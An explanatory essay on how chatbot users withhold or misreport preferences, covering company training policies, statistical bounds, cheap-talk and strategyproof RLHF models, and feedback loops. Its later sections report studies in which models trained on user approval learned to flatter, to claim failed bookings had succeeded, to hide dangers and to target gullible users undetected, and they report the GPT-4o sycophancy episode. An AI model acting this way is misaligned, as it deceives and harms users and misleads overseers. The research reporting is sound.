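The researchers told half the participants that the system would use their behaviour to recommend music to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. In the first session, everyone behaved as they normally would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player chose every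 song at random, so differences in behaviour could not have come from better or worse recommendations.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who thought listening time mattered most. On almost every measure, people who expected personal recommendations behaved differently from those who didn't. Cen and colleagues conclude that people adapt their behaviour to influence what an algorithm will show them later.

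An alternative explanation is that participants were being cooperative. If a researcher mentions the "like" button, people may press it more to be helpful. The researchers argue that this can't be the main explanation, because the promise of recommendations also changed behaviour, although it didn't tell people to use any particular button. That argument is reasonable, but the lack of a significant interaction between the promise of recommendations and the information about likes weakens it. If people used the buttons more to get better recommendations, the information about likes should have had a larger effect on those expecting recommendations. The researchers point out that people who strategise on real platforms may do so out of habit even when they have nothing to gain, which would make the two groups more alike.

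People who press "like" more often may still be reporting honestly. Someone who enjoys a song and learns that the button matters may press it to make that preference easier to detect. The survey at the end gives clearer cases of misreporting. Nearly half of participants said they strategise on the platforms they normally use. Some said they ignore things they like because they don't want the system to recommend too much of the same. Others use private browsing, keep separate accounts for different moods or hide their tastes to avoid being "pigeonholed".

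The survey question gave examples of strategic behaviour before asking people whether they did anything similar, which may have encouraged them to say yes. But the examples respondents gave make sense. Suppose a man enjoys one sentimental ballad a week, but expects the system to play ten if he clicks "like" on one. He ignores the ballad, misreporting his opinion of one song in the hope of giving a more accurate picture of the mix he wants. A system that takes his behaviour at face value will conclude that he dislikes ballads. He would have no reason to hide that he enjoys them if the system played exactly one a week.

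The man may be happy for the company to know that he likes ballads, and doubt only that the algorithm will use the information sensibly. Ruth's wish to avoid a lecture on budgeting is a similar motive. Cen and her colleagues show that people can adapt after reading only a sentence or two about how a system learns, but they studied music, so their results can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users do this. The next section covers formal models of what a learner should infer from such behaviour.

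### What companies do with chats

People can adapt to training only if they know about it, and companies don't make it easy to find out. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was the least direct. Its privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot saying Amazon might use people's interactions to improve its AI models.

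Anthropic had previously trained on users' chats only if they opted in, but in August 2025, while the study was in progress, it announced that it would use them unless people opted out. OpenAI and Microsoft also let users opt out, but Meta's policies didn't describe a clear way to do so. King and her colleagues list an opt-out for Google in a table, but write elsewhere in the paper that Google gave no clear way to opt out. Companies typically left business customers' data out of training unless those customers agreed to include it.

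Companies revise these policies often, so some details may have changed since then, but the general practice seems to have continued into 2026. *Survey*, which the search company DuckDuckGo ran that June, states that most AI chat services still train on conversations unless users opt out.

Even a diligent user would have trouble finding all the relevant terms. King and colleagues had to consult six documents to understand OpenAI's practices, and nearly every company's secondary policies contained important details that its main policy left out. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training on them.

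Some companies also ask users to withhold personal information. Google and OpenAI both disclosed that human reviewers might read chats, and both told people not to enter personal information they wouldn't want others to see. Google's notice begins, "Please don't enter confidential information in your conversations". If Ruth followed this advice, she would leave out her illness and her debt. The warning is sensible given how the companies handle data, but it helps create the gaps in what their systems learn.

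Training on users' data by default also affects whose preferences the model learns from. Some people leave the setting on because they don't mind, and others because they don't know about it. People who object and turn it off are missing from the training data. If they also have unusual preferences, for example because they have more to lose from exposure, the model will learn too little about people like them.

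### Awareness and discomfort

DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 American adults and found that 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. Most (58%) said they were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations for training, including 30% who were very uncomfortable. Only 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data.

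The company has a commercial interest in these results. It runs Duck.ai, which offers anonymous access to other companies' models, and recommends the service at the end of its survey report. It also claims that the more people know about AI companies' practices, the less they like them. The published results don't establish this, because they don't include how comfortable people were before learning about the practices. A list of facts about subpoenas, lawsuits and human reviewers could also make people more uneasy than a neutral question about training would.

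*Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, 2026) provides some independent support for the 47% awareness figure implied by DuckDuckGo's survey. Of the 157 Americans surveyed, most of whom had used ChatGPT, 47.8% understood that companies use what people type to train future models. Another 22.3% said they didn't know what happens to the data.

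But in this study, model training did not make people less willing to take part. Each participant read 12 short descriptions of research studies in which they would talk to an AI about films or medical advice, and said whether they would take part. The descriptions varied in seven ways, including whether the data would be anonymous, how long researchers would keep it and whether it would be used to train the model. On average, people agreed to take part in 61% of the studies.

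Anonymity had by far the largest effect on people's willingness to take part. People were also less willing if researchers would keep their data indefinitely rather than for two months. But they were slightly more willing when the AI would use their data to tailor its responses to them than when it wouldn't train on the data at all. Using the data to make the AI more accurate for everyone had no significant effect, nor did whether OpenAI or the US National Science Foundation had developed the AI.

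These results can be reconciled with DuckDuckGo's, because people can dislike something and still accept it in return for a benefit. DuckDuckGo asked only about comfort and offered people nothing in return. Alzughbi and colleagues also asked participants how comfortable they would feel in each study, and the prospect of training had no significant effect on their answers, though it did make the studies seem more useful. In terms of the privacy calculus, it seems to have raised the perceived benefit without noticeably changing the perceived risk.

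The setting probably mattered too. Alzughbi and her colleagues described research projects with clear terms, some with a promise of full anonymity. Someone who accepts training under those conditions might still object to a company keeping a chat linked to their account. The projects were also hypothetical, so nobody had to share a real medical history.

People who agree to take part may not speak openly. Ruth could join a study about medical advice, approve of the training and still not mention her illness. The scenarios measured whether people would enter the conversation, but not what they would say in it.

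## What does a learner infer when reports are selective or strategic?

Someone who agrees to talk to an AI can still leave out an illness or overstate how much risk she can bear. Statisticians have worked out how missing answers affect an estimate, and economists have studied answers that people choose for their effect on the listener. Both fields show how much of the resulting error a learner can correct, and what it would need to know to do so.

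### The effect of missing answers

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot. Of these, 400 want technical explanations, and 90% of them say so. The other 600 want very simple explanations, which are embarrassing to ask for, and only 30% of them say so.

| | Want A | Want B | Share wanting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Users who disclose | 360 | 180 | 67% |
| Users who stay silent | 40 | 420 | 9% |

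A learner that counts the answers will conclude that 67% of users want A when only 40% do, even though every answer it received was honest.

More users would not correct the estimate. With 540 answers, the usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With a million users and the same disclosure rates, the company would have 540,000 answers and a margin of about 0.1 points, but the estimate would still be the same incorrect 67%.

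The size of the error depends on the ratio between the two disclosure rates:

observed odds = true odds × (A's disclosure rate / B's disclosure rate)

Here the true odds of wanting A are 400 to 600, or 0.67, and the ratio of the rates is 3, so the observed odds are 2. If each answer counted as one comparison in the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated gap between A and B would be 0.7 instead of −0.4, and a reward model would score the less popular option higher.

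If the company knew the disclosure rates, it could correct the error exactly by dividing each count by its rate, which gives 360/0.9 = 400 and 180/0.3 = 600.

Greater trust would correct only part of the error. If the company persuaded twice as many of the embarrassed users to speak, B's disclosure rate would rise to 60% and the company would have 360 answers for each option. Its estimate of the share who want A would fall to 50%, still ten points too high. If the same effort also persuaded everyone who wants A to say so, the estimate would be 53%.

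Trust can increase disclosure without reducing the error. If the rates had started at 45% and 15% and then doubled to 90% and 30%, the estimate would have been 67% both times, because the ratio didn't change. A company that tracks only how many users disclose something could therefore see that number rise while its estimate of which option people prefer gets no more accurate.

### What the data can rule out

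Without the disclosure rates, the company still knows that 360 of its 1,000 users want A and that 460 are silent. The true share who want A could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the silent users do, to 82%, if all of them do.

The economist Charles Manski introduced this way of reasoning about missing answers in 1989 and explains its logic in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The lower bound is the share of all users who disclosed a preference for A, and the upper bound adds the share who didn't answer. The distance between the bounds always equals that second share, here 46%, however large the sample. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) also states the bounds for subgroups, so a company could calculate them for each country or age group, though doing so wouldn't recover the missing answers.

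To get a single number, the company has to assume something about the silent users. Researchers often assume that answers are missing at random, meaning that whether someone answers is unrelated to what they would have said. This assumption gives the 67% estimate. Manski argues that it is rarely credible for passively observed data, and embarrassment is an obvious reason to doubt it here.

Weaker assumptions can also narrow the range. If the company knows only that people who want B are no more likely to speak up than people who want A, the true share can't exceed 67%, so the range becomes 36% to 67%. If it also assumes that people who want A are at most twice as likely to speak up, the range shrinks to between 50% and 67%. This range excludes the true share, because people who want A are actually three times as likely to speak up. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible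 conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

A system that learns from clicks and copied text may instead treat silence as a lack of interest in A, without anyone noticing. It would then estimate that 36% of users want A. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes a response but doesn't bother to copy it. Such a system has no definite record of dislike, and the people who do react are not a random sample. Standard methods address one of these problems by assuming the other doesn't exist.

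The bounds can be very wide in political polls. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examined a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, interviewed 1,532 (about 1.4%), and reported a margin of error of 2.8 points. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54% preferred Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, his true share could have been anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

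Dominitz and Manski suggest reporting the midpoint of the range when nothing is known about the silent group, because this minimises the largest possible error. In the chatbot example, the midpoint is 59%, which could be wrong by at most 23 points, while the usual estimate of 67% could be wrong by 31. Both are far from 40%. The midpoint adds no information about what silent users want.

One objection is that bounds this wide are useless. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach in 1954 and later decided that the errors it allowed for were too large to be of use. Polls are also much more accurate than "1% to 99%" suggests, since the people who answer are seldom the exact opposite of those who don't. But pollsters know this because they can eventually compare their estimates with election results. A company that estimates what its users want has no such results to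 check against, and its response rate may be no better than the pollsters', since very few chatbot users give explicit feedback.

### Guessing the disclosure rates

A company that finds these bounds too wide could try to estimate how willing different users are to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They began with 20,000 chatbot responses that GPT-4 had already scored, and counted about 62% of them as good. They then hid most of the scores, making dissatisfied simulated users up to ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, and tried to recover the 62% figure from the remaining ratings.

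| Method | Estimated share of good responses |
|---|---|
| Simple average of the ratings | 26% |
| Correcting for how often each topic gets ratings | 38% |
| Estimating one pair of response rates for all topics | 85% |
| Estimating separate response rates for each topic | 30% |
| The same, with rough outside estimates of the rates | 55% |

More elaborate statistics did not solve the problem without outside information. For each topic, the researchers could observe only how many responses got a rating and how many of those ratings were positive. From these two counts, they needed to infer the share of good responses, how often satisfied users leave ratings, and how often dissatisfied users do. Many combinations of these three values fit the data equally well. The chatbot example has the same difficulty, since two counts can't determine a true share and two disclosure rates.

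The last method worked better because the researchers gave it rough estimates of the response rates. Its 95% interval was wide, from 38% to 72%, but it contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation, whereas their basic model's interval never did.

This success is less impressive because the researchers told the method to expect about 7% of satisfied users to leave ratings, which is exactly the middle of the range they had used to create the simulated data. They argue that a company could get the necessary figures from its own feedback records. But those records show how many thumbs-down arrive for each thumbs-up, which depends on how good the responses are as well as on how readily each group complains. The company would need separate evidence. For example, it could pick 50 of the 460 silent users at random and persuade all of them to answer. About 4 would want A, which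 would bring the overall estimate close to 40%. This survey works only if those 50 people, who had preferred not to answer before, now answer honestly.

Silence would protect users very little from a company that knew the disclosure rates. Of the 460 silent users in the example, 420 want B, the embarrassing option, so the company could infer with 91% confidence that any given silent user wants it. If users realised this, those who want A would have more reason to speak up, and silence would become even stronger evidence of wanting B. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this kind of unravelling in 1981.

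Their models allow people to withhold information but not to lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with "cheap talk", in which people can say anything at no direct cost. Most messages to a chatbot are cheap talk, because the chatbot can't check, for example, whether a user really is comfortable with risk.

### When the user and the AI want different things

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When an AI learns a user's preferences from their reports, the user is the sender and the AI is the receiver.

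Suppose only Ruth knows how secure her finances are, on a scale from 0 (close to ruin) to 1 (completely safe). The chatbot considers every value equally likely. It chooses how bold its career advice should be on the same scale, and it aims to match her level of security. Ruth wants the advice to be bolder than that by b = 0.1. For each of them, the loss is the square of the distance between the actual advice and their own target. Both know this setup.

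Ruth can't credibly report an exact number. If her true level was 0.5 and the chatbot treated her claims as accurate, she would claim 0.6 to get the advice she wanted. If the chatbot corrected for this by subtracting 0.1 from every claim, she would claim 0.7.

A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose that people below some cut-off, c, say "my finances are shaky" and people above it say "I'm doing fine". The chatbot's best response is to advise at the middle of each range, which is c/2 for the first group and (1 + c)/2 for the second. Someone exactly at the cut-off must like the two pieces of advice equally, so the advice she wants, c + b, has to lie halfway between them:

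c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b

When b is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The chatbot gives advice of 0.15 to people who say their finances are shaky and 0.65 to people who say they are fine. Someone at 0.3 would like advice of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so she does equally well with either answer. Anyone with less secure finances does better by admitting it, because advice of 0.65 would be too bold for her.

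As b grows, the cut-off falls, reaching 0 at b = 1/4. At or above that value, everyone would say they were fine, so the message would convey nothing. The value of b also limits the number of distinct messages. Dean (2017) derives a condition for N messages equivalent to 2N(N − 1)b < 1 in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. Three messages require b to be below 1/12, or about 0.083, so Ruth can use at most two. Even when b is 0.01, the limit is seven.

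Vague answers can therefore be a rational response to a listener whose aims differ from the speaker's. "I'm doing fine" could mean anything from 0.3 to 1, and Ruth stays vague because the chatbot would not believe a more precise answer. A system that learns from her messages may mistake her for someone who has never worked out her finances. Pressing her for a number wouldn't fix this, because the same difference in aims would give her a reason to inflate it.

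The vagueness leaves both sides worse off. With no information, the chatbot's advice would typically miss its own target by 0.29 (the square root of the average squared error). With two messages, the typical miss is 0.18. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, that both sides prefer the more informative arrangement when their losses take this squared-error form.

Wolitzky also notes that the receiver in this model cannot commit in advance to how it will use a message. If the chatbot could make a binding promise to give advice 0.1 bolder than whatever Ruth reported, and she believed it, she would have no reason to exaggerate. She would get the advice she wants, and the chatbot would miss its own target by only about 0.1. Even by its own standard, it would do better this way than by relying on its own judgement and a vague answer.

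Shared interests make full honesty possible but don't guarantee it. Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" outcome, in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender has no reason to make them informative. If users have learned that a chatbot disregards what they tell it, they may stop explaining, and the chatbot will then gain little from paying attention.

The model probably understates how much people reveal. It assumes people don't mind lying, but in the coin-tossing experiments described earlier, many people reported their losing tosses honestly even though lying would have paid. It also covers only a single exchange, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day can learn how it treats her answers. Finally, the model assumes Ruth knows how far the chatbot's aims differ from hers, but in practice she has to guess, so her answers will depend on the difference she suspects.

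### Pulling the average

When a company pools the answers of many raters, each rater may try to pull the result towards their own preference. Suppose five people are choosing how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ideals are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5. If the person who wants 8 reports 10, the mean rises to 5.4, closer to what they want.

The median, or middle value, stays at 5. The person who wants 8 could change it only by reporting a number below 5, which would move it further from 8. The people who want 2 and 4 could change it only by reporting a number above 5, which would move it further from what they want. The person who wants 5 already has it. As long as everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal, nobody can gain by misreporting, so the median is strategyproof.

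If the company used the mean and all five people exaggerated as much as they could, they would report 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. The mean would still be 5, because the exaggerations happen to cancel out. But the company's records would show a group split between extremes, even though most members' real preferences are fairly close together.

A strategyproof method such as the median removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't give people a reason to answer, and missing answers can change the result. If the people who want 6 and 8 say nothing, the median of the remaining three answers is 4.

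Raters who train a chatbot usually compare responses instead of scoring them, and they can misreport comparisons too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a finding by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF implicitly combines raters' preferences much like a Borda count, in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

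### The cost of strategyproof training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a group of raters who each label a fixed set of comparisons and care about how the finished AI behaves. It calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect a better result by labelling according to false preferences, whatever the other raters do. The paper uses an example with two raters to show that existing methods are not strategyproof.

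One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Response A has a moderate amount of both, while response B has more detail and no warmth. The system picks the response with the higher total value.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the detail rater | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the warmth rater | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the detail rater pretends to get | 0 | 0.75 |
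| Total the system calculates | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the system picks A. If the detail rater pretends to dislike warmth, the system picks B, and that rater gains 0.25 while the other loses 0.5. In a more extreme example, one dishonest rater reduces the total to almost nothing by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about.

Preventing strategic reporting can greatly reduce raters' total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters can achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total. That limit is 20% with five raters and 1% with a hundred.

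The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes, either one voter always decides or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow a single rater or be limited to two outcomes. Following one rater can produce a bad result for the group. Suppose that rater's favourite response is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other four, while a different response is worth almost 1 to all five. The method would choose the first response, with a total value of 1, over the second, with a total value of nearly 5.

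This is a worst case, because following any one rater loses little when raters mostly agree. The median in the earlier example avoided the problem because everyone's preferences lay along a single line, which the theorem does not assume.

The researchers' own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses a similar restriction. It first fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons to estimate how much weight that rater gives each feature, such as detail or warmth. It then allows for a range of error around each estimate and takes the median weight for each feature across the raters. Finally, it chooses the behaviour that would score best if the errors were as unfavourable as possible.

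Nobody could gain by misreporting if the estimates were perfect, but with real data an estimation error can change the median's direction, so a rater might still gain a little. The limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons would halve it. Adding raters makes the median more representative but also magnifies the effect of estimation errors. According to the formula, if the company doubled the number of raters, each would need to label four times as many comparisons to keep that part of the error constant.

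The guarantees depend on several assumptions. Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of features the developer already knows, and their honest choices must follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The comparisons must vary enough to reveal the weight each rater gives each feature. The developer must also be able to adjust each feature independently. This last assumption lets the method avoid the worst case by turning one complicated choice into a separate majority decision about each feature. It is also the least realistic, since no response can be both very short and completely thorough.

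Using the median can also override a minority with strong preferences. Suppose three raters give warmth a weight of −1 and two give it a weight of 4. The median is −1, so the method would make the chatbot cold. The mean is 1, so warmth would produce more total satisfaction. The method performs well when the median is close to the mean, which is more likely if opinions are spread evenly on both sides of the median.

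In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy labels and ask which ways of combining preferences are strategyproof. One is to hold a separate vote on each pair of responses the AI is likely to have to choose between. Because a vote records only which response someone prefers, exaggerating the strength of a preference achieves nothing. Another is to pick one person at random and follow their preferences. Lying doesn't help here either, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and then they get what they asked for. In the example of the detail and warmth raters, a random pick would produce an average total of 0.875, compared with 1 for the best choice and 0.75 when the detail rater manipulates the system.

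Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that every strategyproof method in effect offers each person a menu and gives them their favourite item on it. Other people's reports determine each person's menu, so nobody can improve their own menu by lying.

All of this assumes that raters want to influence the finished AI, but they may have other motives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that labellers can be inattentive, ideologically motivated or strategic, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who misreport to increase their pay. Aggregating by median would not make a hurried rater read the responses, but payments that reward truthful answers might. A later section discusses these payments.

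### When the AI shares the user's goal

A more optimistic approach is to build an AI that has no separate aims. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human knows what produces the reward, and the robot has to find out. Because they share the reward, b in the cheap-talk model is 0, and the human has a reason to teach what the robot has a reason to learn.

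In their example, a woman first makes two office supplies while the robot watches. The robot can then make either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. She slightly prefers staples, valuing each at 0.51 and each paperclip at 0.49. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would take this as a sign that she strongly prefers staples and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

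The human has chosen her action for its effect on the robot, much as a strategic rater does. But she and the robot share a goal, so she wants it to understand her better. Strategic behaviour therefore need not be a problem if the learner expects it. In simulations where a robot learned to navigate a grid, demonstrations designed to teach conveyed the goal better than demonstrations that collected the most reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later extended the approach to larger problems and to humans who are not perfectly rational, and teaching emerged again.

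Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their solution assumes the two players can coordinate perfectly beforehand, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". The solution also requires the person to know that the robot shares her goal. Ruth can't inspect a chatbot's objective, and the company that built it may want her to stay subscribed or click on advertisements. If she doubts that the chatbot shares her goal, she may behave as though b were large even if it is 0.

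Suppose the chatbot's objective is in fact to give Ruth advice as bold as she would like, but she suspects that it will tone everything down by 0.3. To compensate, she describes her finances as more secure than they are. The chatbot treats her description as accurate and gives advice that is 0.3 bolder than she wanted. A chatbot that allowed for some exaggeration would have made a smaller mistake.

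A learner that wrongly assumes people are cooperative will also misinterpret silence. Suppose 30% of people who ask about changing careers have serious debts, and the chatbot assumes that 95% of them would mention those debts, as a cooperative teacher would. When Ruth says nothing about debt, the chatbot estimates a 2% chance that she has any. If only 30% of indebted people would mention their debts, because the rest distrust the chatbot, the correct estimate is 23%.

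## Does the AI change the preferences it is trying to learn?

Models of selective and strategic reporting treat Ruth's preferences as fixed and describe how much of them she reveals. But the chatbot's replies may affect what she wants. If they do, the company's record of her preferences will partly reflect the chatbot's influence.

### How the loop works

Suppose Ruth hasn't decided between her accounting firm and the studio, and mentions one evening that the studio appeals to her. The chatbot replies that this sounds brave and true to who she is. She enjoys the reply, clicks the thumbs-up button and goes on to talk about her father, who never finished anything he started. The chatbot's memory now includes her interest in the studio and a personal reason for it, so its next reply praises the plan in more personal terms, and she approves of that too. Memory can change Ruth's conversations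 in this way within days. The company also collects ratings like hers and trains its next model to produce more of the replies that earned them, which changes everyone's conversations over months.

Ruth may still want what she wanted before and simply like being praised, in which case her ratings are a poor guide to her preferences. She may have picked up a false belief, for instance that small studios usually offer good health insurance. Or she may have been undecided until the conversations settled her preference. Her later statement that she wants the studio job would then be honest, and no method for detecting lies or filling in missing answers would find anything wrong with it.

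### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when developers train it directly on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

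| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip or a table when the booking tool has failed | Good news | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a harmful action the user is unsure about | A pleasant experience after taking the action | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
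| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse the user's view, however extreme |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

The advice setting is closest to Ruth's situation because its users had not made up their minds. In one example, a transplant patient wonders whether to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The model encourages a break, and the patient skips the dose and reports feeling free. Anyone reading only the ratings would see a satisfied user. But the researchers had set up the simulation so that users enjoyed the harmful choice, so the experiment shows what a model learns if people react this way, not how often they do.

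Most people presumably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues also ran the personal-problem setting with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model, which could read notes about each user's character, learned to behave badly with the 2% and normally with everyone else. In a demonstration, two versions of a man called Mateo sent the same message about losing his temper at work and at home. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and told him his wife should be more submissive.

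Training would produce this because flattering only gameable users earns the most approval. Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Honest advice wins approval from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable users, while flattery wins it from 20% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable users. Overall approval is then 79.0% if everyone gets honest advice, 21.4% if everyone gets flattery, and 80.2% if only gameable users get flattery. A company watching overall satisfaction would probably not notice the 1.2-point gain from targeting.

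Targeting depends on information about the user. In further tests, where half the users were gameable, models could also identify the gameable users from small differences in their first messages or from what they said next. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. When users disclose more about themselves, a model can give them better advice but can also target them more easily.

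The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It also improved the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could make a harmful model look safe. Those tests were already poor at catching the problem. Models trained with entirely gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and with 2% gameable users there was no difference.

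Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but none of the four versions they tried was best overall. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all. When the booking tool failed for a user who had asked about a film festival pass, the model suggested that reading so many subtitles might be tiring. The user had raised this worry earlier, so the reply would have looked like considerate advice.

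### The GPT-4o update

A related problem reached the public on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By April 27, the company had concluded that the updated model was too sycophantic. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

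OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own changes, and it did not isolate how much the ratings contributed.

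The tests before release relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped train the model. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the model based on the users' response.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and to let people choose between default personalities. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

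Users continued to complain. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Using word lists, it estimates that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 10% expressed positive feelings about it. These figures can't measure how common sycophancy was, because the researchers searched for posts about it and users' memories were not always reliable. For example, one user recalled the April version as objective.

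Some of the users' remedies for flattery affect what a chatbot can learn about them. One person started asking neutral questions with no personal context, so that ChatGPT couldn't guess which answer they hoped for. Others tested it with bad ideas or pretended to be somebody else. People who notice flattery may therefore withhold or misreport their preferences to get a straight answer. Those who enjoy the flattery, or don't notice it, would then supply a larger share of the sincere data.

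### What real users approve of

The study by Williams and colleagues had no real users, and OpenAI did not publish its ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real conversations. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their values.

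Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Training a model to win these ratings could make such conversations more common. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

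The link between risk and approval doesn't prove that users approved of being influenced. Risky conversations were more common on subjects such as relationships, where people may give warmer ratings than for help with code. The researchers acknowledge that some users may also sincerely want someone else to decide for them.

### Replies that depend on earlier disclosures

For the loop to work within a single relationship, what a user has already revealed must affect how the chatbot replies. Kwok and colleagues tested this with their simulated users. They paired conversations that moved gradually from surface facts to emotional vulnerability with ones that were vulnerable throughout, and conversations that moved from vulnerable to shallow with ones that stayed shallow. They ended both conversations in each pair with the same message and compared the replies of four models, including GPT-5.6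 Sol, on 26 measures of behaviour.

The earlier conversation made a statistically significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons, or 14%. It most often affected whether the model accepted or challenged the user's own account of their situation, which differed significantly in 18 of 32 comparisons. For example, when a user said they were concentrating on work and climbing, the model called this a smart way to manage their energy after the gradual conversation, but a "shield" against their real feelings after the conversation that was vulnerable throughout. So a long history of deep disclosure can lead a chatbot to tell people they don't mean what they say, and doesn't always make it more agreeable.

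The total exposure to deep disclosure seemed to matter more than any single confession.

| What differed between the conversations | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Depth and the number of deep messages together | 85 of 416 (20%) |
| Average depth alone | 10 of 1,248 (0.8%) |
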